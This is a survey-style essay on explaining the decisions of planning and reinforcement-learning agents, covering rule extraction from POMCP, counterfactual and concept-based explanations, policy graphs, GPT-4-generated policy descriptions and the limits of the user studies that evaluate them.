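Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli (2020), in *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning*, extract rules from a planner that solves such problems by simulation. POMCP, the planner, represents its belief by a large sample of possible states, tries out sequences of actions in a simulator, and picks the action with the best average result. It never writes down a policy. An expert therefore supplies a rule with blanks, such as "open the right door if the probability of treasure there is at least $x$", and a solver fills in the numbers that contradict as few recorded decisions as possible. For one Tiger recording, it found:

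```
listen     :- P(right) <= 0.847, P(left) <= 0.847
open_right :- P(right) >= 0.966
open_left  :- P(left)  >= 0.966
```

No rule applies when the agent's belief is between 0.847 and 0.966. The belief jumps from about 0.85 to about 0.97, so the recording contains no decisions in that range for the solver to use. The thresholds describe the beliefs at which the planner acted and don't show whether it would open a door at 0.95.

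The decisions that break a rule can be more informative than the rule. Mazzi and colleagues also studied a robot that chooses its speed on a path with hidden obstacles, and deliberately gave its planner a wrong setting. Under the extracted rule, the robot drives fast if the current stretch is clear with probability at least 0.910, or heavily obstructed with probability at most 0.013, or if two weaker conditions hold together. The rule failed to match 33 of 3,500 decisions. Most of these were close to a threshold, as one would expect when a simple rule summarizes a complicated planner, but four were far from one. In one of those four, the robot drove fast although it assigned almost equal probability to a clear, a lightly obstructed and a heavily obstructed path.

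On Tiger, where an exact solution is available for comparison, the method identified the planner's mistakes much better than a general-purpose anomaly detector. But the method had an advantage because the expert's template already required at least 90% confidence before opening a door.

Belief rules can also restrict the planner's next action, as in *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021). An action with a rule is allowed only if the belief satisfies or nearly satisfies the rule, and the planner chooses among the allowed actions as usual. Like any shield, such a rule explains only why the planner avoided an action.

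*Learning Logic Specifications for Policy Guidance in POMDPs* (Meli, Castellini and Farinelli, 2024) uses learned rules as advice to the planner. The advice worked about as well as heuristics that experts had written for each task, and it also worked on larger maps. *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (Veronese, Meli and Farinelli, 2025) adds time to the rules, with one condition for starting an action and another for continuing it. A robot that collects rocks might start going east because a promising rock is two squares away, and continue because it is now one square away. With POMCP, the simulations favor the suggested actions, but every other action keeps some chance of being tried. Given enough simulations, the planner can therefore overrule bad advice, so the explanation "it went east because the rule suggested it" may be false even when the rule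 did suggest east.

### How different would the belief have to be?

A threshold can also come from the costs of the alternatives. Suppose a robot is looking for an exit. Corridor A is 5 metres away. If it leads to the exit, the robot has 10 metres left to go. If it is a dead end, exploring it takes 10 metres, and getting out through corridor B takes another 25. Going straight to B is certain to work and takes 20 metres in total. If $P$ is the robot's estimate that A leads to the exit, the expected distance through A is

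$$5+10P+35(1-P)=40-25P ,$$

which is less than 20 if $P$ exceeds 0.8. A robot with an estimate of 0.9 tries A. A useful explanation is that it would have gone to B if it had put the chance below 0.8.

*Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments* (Stein, 2021) produces explanations of this form for robots whose estimates come from a neural network. The method adjusts the network until the robot prefers the other route, then reports how the estimates changed. It uses only the few most important estimates to guide the adjustment, so that the change of route doesn't depend on changes the explanation leaves out. The same adjustment can also correct a robot's behavior. In simulated buildings based on real floor plans, robots trained with this procedure travelled 9.1% less than robots without learning, and 12.7% less after such corrections.

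The method doesn't explain why the network estimated 0.9. The estimate comes from a camera image, and a green marking on the wall may have raised it, rightly or wrongly.

### Questions to a search tree

A planner that simulates many futures stores them in a tree, which users can query. Veronese and colleagues describe a system for transport services that translates users' questions into computation tree logic, a language for statements such as "on every branch, the passenger eventually arrives" or "on some branch, the bus is late". A program checks the statement against the tree and turns the result into a sentence. Users can ask about the chosen action, an alternative, or what might happen later.

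"On every branch" covers only the branches in the tree, which are a sample of the possible outcomes. The program checks those branches exactly. But if an accident follows an action 1% of the time, 100 independent simulations of that action have a 37% chance of including no accident, in which case the program will report that no accident occurs on any branch.

### A map of the whole policy

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) summarizes a policy as a graph. Each node is a group of states in which the agent takes the same action, and each arrow is labeled with the probability of moving from one group to another. The graph shows how a single decision fits into the policy, for example that the agent is making a part now because it usually assembles the product two steps later.

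Their algorithm first groups recorded states by action. It then looks for a yes-or-no feature $f$ that makes a large difference to the value of the states within a group, using the measure

$$I_f=(q_0-q_1)\sqrt{p_0p_1}.$$

Here, $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the average values of states without and with the feature, and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are their shares of the group. The algorithm splits the group with the largest difference, in either direction, and repeats this until all differences are small.

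The measure scores one feature at a time, so it can miss combinations. Suppose an agent walks to a door with a key, and each may be red or blue. The state is worth 0.9 if the colours match and 0.1 if they don't. When all four combinations are equally common, the average value is 0.5 for each key colour and each door colour, so both features score zero. The graph then keeps all four combinations in one node and predicts that the door opens half the time, although the result is certain for each one.

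Even without this problem, an arrow's probability is an average over a group. Each prediction uses only the current node, not the path the agent took to reach it. Topin and Veloso measured the effect in a simulated factory with 15 kinds of item and 32,768 states. The graph predicted future actions correctly when production steps had fixed results, but when the results were random, its accuracy fell steadily for actions further ahead. The graphs stayed small, however, even as the factory grew to over a billion states. Veronese and colleagues object that researchers usually don't check how well summaries of this general kind match the agent, which makes such measurements valuable.

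### Why one bad outcome refutes nothing

If the agent steps forward because this has an 80% chance of success, that explanation remains just as good if the agent then slips. In one Frozen Lake history, the agent chose to go left despite at least a 60% chance of falling into a hole, but it slipped sideways and survived. HXP still gave the move a score of 0.315 for "falls into a hole", far above any other move in that history, because the score depends on the likely outcomes of a move rather than the actual one.

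Repeated outcomes can cast doubt on an estimated probability. If steps succeed 80% of the time, three or fewer successes in ten attempts should occur less than once in a thousand sets of ten, so such a result is a reason to doubt the 80% figure. The agent may still have chosen the step for the reason given, but that reason rests on a false estimate.

Users benefit from seeing the range of possible outcomes beforehand. In *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023) present a best case, a worst case and a most probable case for what the agent will do next. Finding these exactly is hard, so they train two further policies that control the environment, one to help the agent and one to harm it. A user who has seen the worst case won't take a single accident as proof that the agent misjudged the situation. However, the three cases don't show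 how likely the worst one is, which may be what a user most needs to know.

### Rule and cause

"The agent went to the key because it was not holding it" is a causal statement, in a narrow sense, if the agent runs the rule list, because changing the value of `holding(key)` that the rules receive changes the action. The same sentence still sounds causal when it describes a neural network and is based on an extracted rule, but then the evidence is only that the fact and the action occurred together in the recordings. For example, rules about the ball can fit the behavior of a Pong network that actually follows the opponent's paddle.

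A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as a higher income on a refused loan application. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue that this idea doesn't transfer directly to agents that act over time, whose choices also depend on goals and plans. On the grid, "if it had been holding the key, it would have gone to the door" is true, but the agent would first have to walk to the key, and by then it would be somewhere else with less time left.

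The rules contain no information about whether the action caused the result. Claiming that the agent reached the goal because it fetched the key requires knowing what would have happened if it had not. A model of the environment provides this, and HXP uses one to compare the action with its alternatives.

However, the comparison is between chances, and the model can't determine whether an agent that slipped and ran out of time would have arrived by another route. If ice on one square caused the slip, another route might have avoided it, but a wheel that jams at random moments might have jammed there too. Both causes fit the same model, in which a step fails with probability 0.2.

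### When the model is wrong

A sufficient reason doesn't use transition probabilities, so it still holds if the floor becomes more slippery. It can fail if new combinations of facts become possible. With a second key on the grid, an agent that already has one can face the other. The full reason for `pick_up`, "facing a key and not holding one", is still correct, but the shortened reason, "facing a key", now wrongly predicts `pick_up`.

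Explanations that rely on a model inherit its errors. If steps on the grid succeed only half the time, the chance of reaching the goal in the example with $k=2$ is 0.50 instead of 0.90, and the score of stepping forward is 0.42 instead of 0.68. Stepping forward is still the best choice there, but in the course example an error in the model can make the recommendation worse than the alternative. If a course has become harder and the student's true chance of completing the electives is 0.55, the recommendation is worth 73 and the alternative 79. The system would still present the recommendation as the best choice, because it checks it against the same outdated model.

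Khan and colleagues estimated their model from the records of 14,000 students, so it was based on real outcomes, but it left out students' interests and career plans. Most students who still rejected a recommendation after reading the explanation did so because of something the model didn't include. For the handwashing system, they assumed that the program could observe every state, although the original system had to work with uncertain observations. The explanations therefore leave out the possibility that the program is wrong about what the person is doing.

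Models of other agents are particularly uncertain. In Connect4, Saulières and colleagues didn't know how an average opponent plays, so they treated the moves of a second trained agent as the most likely replies. A move that this agent would exploit may be harmless against a beginner. In the drone problem, they fixed the wind's effect on all but one drone to keep the calculation manageable, and they note that the results explain a simpler problem than the original.

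When states are hidden, a wrong model makes the agent's belief itself wrong. If the Tiger agent hears correctly only 70% of the time but assumes 85%, two sounds from the left make it 97% confident that the tiger is there, when the true probability is 84%. It then opens the other door, which loses about 7 points on average. "Because it was 97% sure" correctly explains why it opened the door. Checking how often the treasure was there when the agent was 97% sure would reveal the mistake, which can't be seen from the rule or the belief alone.

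## Turning rules into answers people can use

A passenger whose car brakes at an intersection may want to know why. The rule `slower :- obs_is_crossing(V), obs_is_close(V, D), D <= 20` contains the answer, but few passengers can read it. The simplest solution is a template, a fixed sentence with blanks for the action and conditions. Filling in the blanks gives "The car slowed down because a vehicle was crossing and was close."

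### What a fixed sentence adds

The fixed words in a template need as much checking as the words in the blanks. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) describes a 2017 system by Hayes and Shah that answers questions such as when an agent will take a certain action. The system finds a logical formula that covers most of the relevant states and converts it to text. If the text leaves out "most", readers won't know that the rule has exceptions.

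Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use templates to explain why an agent took one route and not another. They train an extra network for each source of reward $c$, such as a goal or a dangerous obstacle, with the target

$$U_c(s_t,a_t)=|r^c_{t+1}|+\gamma\max_{a'}U_c(s_{t+1},a').$$

The system averages these values along both routes and states the comparison in a sentence. One example mentions dangerous blue obstacles near the lower route and ends with "going up feels safer". But the numbers don't measure safety. Because of the maximum, $U_c$ is high wherever the agent could reach the obstacle quickly if it tried. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and a penalty of 1, an obstacle three steps away gives a value of 0.81, even if the agent would never step on it.

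### Answers in the user's own concepts

A template works only if the user understands the predicates. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) let users name the concepts instead. A classifier learns each concept from examples of states where it is true and where it is false, so the agent can use any internal representation. In *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, Kambhampati argues for this division, since people need symbols to give advice and understand the reply, whether or not intelligence needs them.

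In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent plans to jump over a skull on its way to a key. A user asks why it doesn't just walk left. The system tries this in the agent's model of the game, finds that the move fails, and looks for a missing precondition, a condition that must hold for the move to work:

1. List the concepts that are false in the state where the move failed.
2. Sample nearby states by taking random steps from states on the two routes.
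3. Whenever the move works in a sampled state, cross off every listed concept that is false there.
4. Report a concept that is left. If none is left, ask the user for more concepts.

Suppose the list contains `on_ladder`, `holding_key` and `no_skull_on_left`. If the agent can walk left in a state with no ladder, no key and no skull, only `no_skull_on_left` stays on the list. The answer is then that the move failed because there was a skull on the left.

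A concept unrelated to the move can also survive by luck. If it is true in 99% of states, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 independent samples. Starting from even odds, the probability that a surviving concept like this is a real precondition is only 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Sreedharan and colleagues calculate this kind of confidence, also allowing for classifier errors. The search found the right precondition in every test, but its confidence was just 0.51 in one case with a very common concept. They warn that explanations built from a user's own concepts can easily confirm what the user already believes, so the system should withhold low-confidence explanations.

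If the alternative would work but costs more, the system reports a lower bound on the cost. In a modified version of the game, attacking with a skull on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

These answers hold only near the sampled states. In *Leveraging PDDL to Make Inscrutable Agents Interpretable*, Sreedharan and Kambhampati point out that the full precondition for walking left is "not next to a skull, or has a sword". The first screen has no sword, so samples from it give only "not next to a skull", and a user who applies that rule to later screens will be wrong. They also distinguish explaining why a decision is better than an alternative from explaining how the system reached it. The skull explains why walking left is a bad idea, but this doesn't show that the agent considered the skull.

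### Policies described by a language model

*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces INSIGHT, which learns Atari policies as equations over object positions and has GPT-4 explain them. Given only the equations for Pong, GPT-4 replied that the policy was complex. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote a longer prompt that describes the game, gives every variable a meaningful name, and has GPT-4 trace how positions affect action scores and how scores affect probabilities. The prompt also requires GPT-4 to base every conclusion on the equations.

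To explain one decision, the prompt also supplies the action, the position of every object in the last four frames, and the gradient of the action's log-probability for each position. These are the largest gradients in the published example, where the agent moved its paddle up:

| Object | Largest gradient, ignoring sign |
|---|---|
| The agent's own paddle | 0.049 |
| The opponent's paddle | 0.021 |
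| The ball | 0.001 |

The decision was more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball, as GPT-4's explanation stated, so the numbers don't support the natural explanation, "It moved up to meet the ball." Delfosse and colleagues found the same sensitivity to the opponent's paddle in their Pong agents and considered it a weakness.

The supplied values can be wrong too, so a sentence that matches the policy's input perfectly can still misdescribe the game. In the example, the agent's paddle is at the very bottom of the screen for three frames and at the very top in the fourth, which is almost certainly an error in reading the screen. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-4 got the paddle's movement wrong and suggest that such fluctuations were the cause.

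Conflicting instructions in the prompt can cause another kind of error. The prompt includes an instruction to rely entirely on the equations, values and gradients, but also a suggestion to discuss whether the move would earn a point, which GPT-4 can't determine from them. Newer language models are much better at algebra than GPT-4 and would probably misread fewer equations, but they would get the same conflicting instructions. Luo and colleagues leave a quantitative evaluation of the explanations to future work.

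### Checking a sentence against the rules

One can check a sentence by splitting it into separate claims and changing one fact at a time. Suppose the agent on the key-and-door grid follows the three-line rule list, and a language model writes: "It is going to the key because it has no key, the door is locked, and this is the safest route."

| Claim | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It has no key | Set `holding(key)` to true | The action changes, so this is a reason |
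| The door is locked | Unlock the door | The action stays the same, so this is true but not a reason |
| This is the safest route | Look for routes or risks in the rules | There are none, so the claim needs other evidence |
| Left out: it isn't facing the key | Set `facing(key)` to true | The action changes to `pick_up`, so a reason is missing |

Testing an explanation sometimes requires changing more than one fact at a time. If the Seaquest submarine has two reasons to surface and each is sufficient, it will still surface when only one is changed. If the rules only imitate a network, someone also has to repeat the tests on the network.

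### Letting people ask for examples

ASQ-IT, the system of Amitai and colleagues, answers questions with video clips and leaves the interpretation to the user. In a simulated highway, the user picks a start, an end and a condition from menus, and the system translates the choices into temporal logic. A request for clips in which the agent moves from lane 1 to lane 4 while staying behind another car becomes

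$$\text{lane}_1\wedge\text{behind}\wedge X(\text{behind}\ U\ \text{lane}_4),$$

where $X$ means "from the next frame" and $U$ means "until". A program then searches a library of recorded driving for matching clips. The menus allow 30,000 different queries.

The clips are recordings of real behaviour, so they show accurately what the agent did, but they include only successful matches to a query. One participant asked for a difficult lane change to see whether the agent would fail, and the researchers had to explain that the system never returns failed attempts. An empty result is also ambiguous, because the agent may be unable to do something or may just not have done it in the recordings.

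### What the user studies found

| Study | Participants and task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sreedharan and colleagues | 20 students choose the more useful explanation of a failed plan | Naming only the failed action and state | 19 preferred the missing precondition |
| The same | 20 students do this for a costly plan | The exact cost of each step | 16 preferred the concepts |
| The same | 48 students solve a box-pushing puzzle | Heat maps | 44 seconds with concepts, 134 with heat maps |
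| Alabdulkarim and colleagues | 81 people predict an agent's route twice | Map of state values; average values of both routes; no explanation | Both right: 86%, against 63%, 67% and 55% |
| Amitai and colleagues | 38 people match queries to clips and descriptions | Guessing (25%) | About 90% right on four of six questions |
| The same | 13 graduate students look for the trigger of a fault | Clips chosen automatically | Exact trigger found by 4 of 8 with queries, 1 of 5 without |

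The effect in the puzzle study is large, but it concerns the game more than an agent. Players had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. When a push failed, one group read that the switch had to be on, which is most of the solution, while the other saw a heat map with the switch highlighted. The study had no group without explanations, and the researchers discarded 12 of the 60 responses because those participants didn't report looking at their explanations.

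In the route study, the percentages correspond to 18 of 21 people with the new explanations, 12 of 19 with the value map, 14 of 21 with average values and 11 of 20 with no explanation. Only the difference between the new explanations and no explanation was statistically significant. The new explanations named the dangerous objects, which participants needed to know for the next prediction. Adding a group that was simply told "blue squares are dangerous" would help show how much of the benefit came from knowing this fact and how much from explaining the agent.

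The fault-finding study was too small to show which system works better. If both were equally good, the query group would still get at least four of the five correct answers by chance about 32% of the time. The fault also suited the menus, because the agent tried to crash after being in lane 2 and above another car, and both conditions were menu options. Users who suspected speed or distance couldn't have asked about them.

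The change in scores in this study is hard to interpret. The query group's average rose from 1.0 to 1.9 out of 3 between its first hypotheses and its final answers, while the other group's fell from 2.0 to 1.4. But listing the right trigger among several hypotheses earned 2 points, and the final answer had to be a single hypothesis, which could earn only 0, 1 or 3, so anyone who first scored 2 had to end with a different score even if they learned nothing. How participants worked is more informative. Six of the eight with queries revised their hypotheses, compared with one of the other five, who complained that they couldn't get the clips they needed to test their ideas.

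### Symbols that steer a mobile network

Explanations can also be useful when no one reads them. *SYMBXRL* (Duttagupta, Jabbari and colleagues, 2025) describes the behaviour of agents that manage mobile networks in terms such as `inc(users, Q4)`, which means that the number of users has risen and is in the top quarter of values. The system then uses these descriptions to find a similar past situation in which another action earned more reward, and substitutes that action for the agent's choice.

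The system can replace an agent's action with one that did better in a similar past situation. For an agent that decides which of seven users to serve at the same time, this raised the median total reward by 12%. An operator can also add a rule such as "don't schedule user 6", and the system then picks the best past action that obeys it. Reward still rose with this rule, whereas simply deleting user 6 from the agent's choices made it fall. When the system replaces an action, the correct explanation is that another action did better in a similar situation, and an explanation of the agent's network no longer applies.

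The gain shows that the symbols carry useful information for a program, but Duttagupta and colleagues didn't test whether network engineers understand them. They judge clarity by inspection and measure compactness by counting the possible nodes in a graph of an agent's actions. For the agent that chooses among seven users, the count is 75, compared with 128 for an earlier method. For another agent, which divides network capacity among three kinds of traffic, the count is 180, compared with 31,752 for the earlier method. The system calculates the quarters from the data it has seen so far, so `Q4` can stand for different numbers of users on different days.

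### What each measure leaves out

| Measure | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Length or number of checks | There is little to read | Whether the words are clear or the rules are true |
| Fidelity | The rules match the agent's actions | Whether anyone can use the rules |
| Predicting the next action | People can anticipate the agent in the tested situations | Whether they know the agent's reasons |
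| Finding faults | People can locate the planted fault | Faults that the vocabulary can't express |
| Satisfaction | People like the explanation | Whether it is correct |

Short rules are easier to read only if the reader understands the words. In the first ASQ-IT study, about 90% of the wrong answers came from people either confusing relations, such as whether the agent was behind a car or in front of it, or misreading or ignoring the condition on the whole clip. Counting conditions, as Emunds and colleagues did for NEXUS, misses this difficulty because it treats `behind` as a single easy check. Shortening an explanation can also remove what people want from it. Sreedharan and colleagues' participants mostly preferred the concept-based explanations, although the alternatives were much shorter.

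Satisfaction mainly reflects whether an explanation seems clear and complete, and a reader usually can't tell whether it is true. In the route study, people rated the new explanations significantly higher than the value maps for understandability (4.4 against 3.0 out of 5) and satisfaction (3.7 against 2.6), but the difference in correct predictions wasn't significant. The study had only about 20 people per group, so it may have missed a real difference in accuracy. The ratings couldn't have revealed an error in the explanations. Giving some participants equally fluent explanations with the wrong reason could show how much ratings depend on truth.

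Veronese and colleagues argue for measures that need no users, such as activation rate. They object that user studies serve a particular audience and give subjective results that vary between groups. Automatic measures are also easy to repeat at every stage of training and over thousands of states. The counterargument is that no such measure would have detected the confusion about `behind`, and that a perfectly faithful rule is useless to someone who misreads it. Veronese and colleagues present their measures as an addition to user studies.

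People's understanding of the agent depends on how often the rules match it and how often people apply the rules correctly. If the rules match the agent in 90% of states, and people correctly work out what the rules recommend in 90%, then people are right about the agent in at least 80%. Clearer wording can't make up for rules that match the agent poorly. Alabdulkarim and colleagues found that their extra networks, combined directly, picked the agent's action in only 72% of states, so even a perfect reader who relied on them alone would be wrong in the other 28%. User studies should include states where the explanation is wrong, because people tested only where it is right will seem to understand the agent better than they do.
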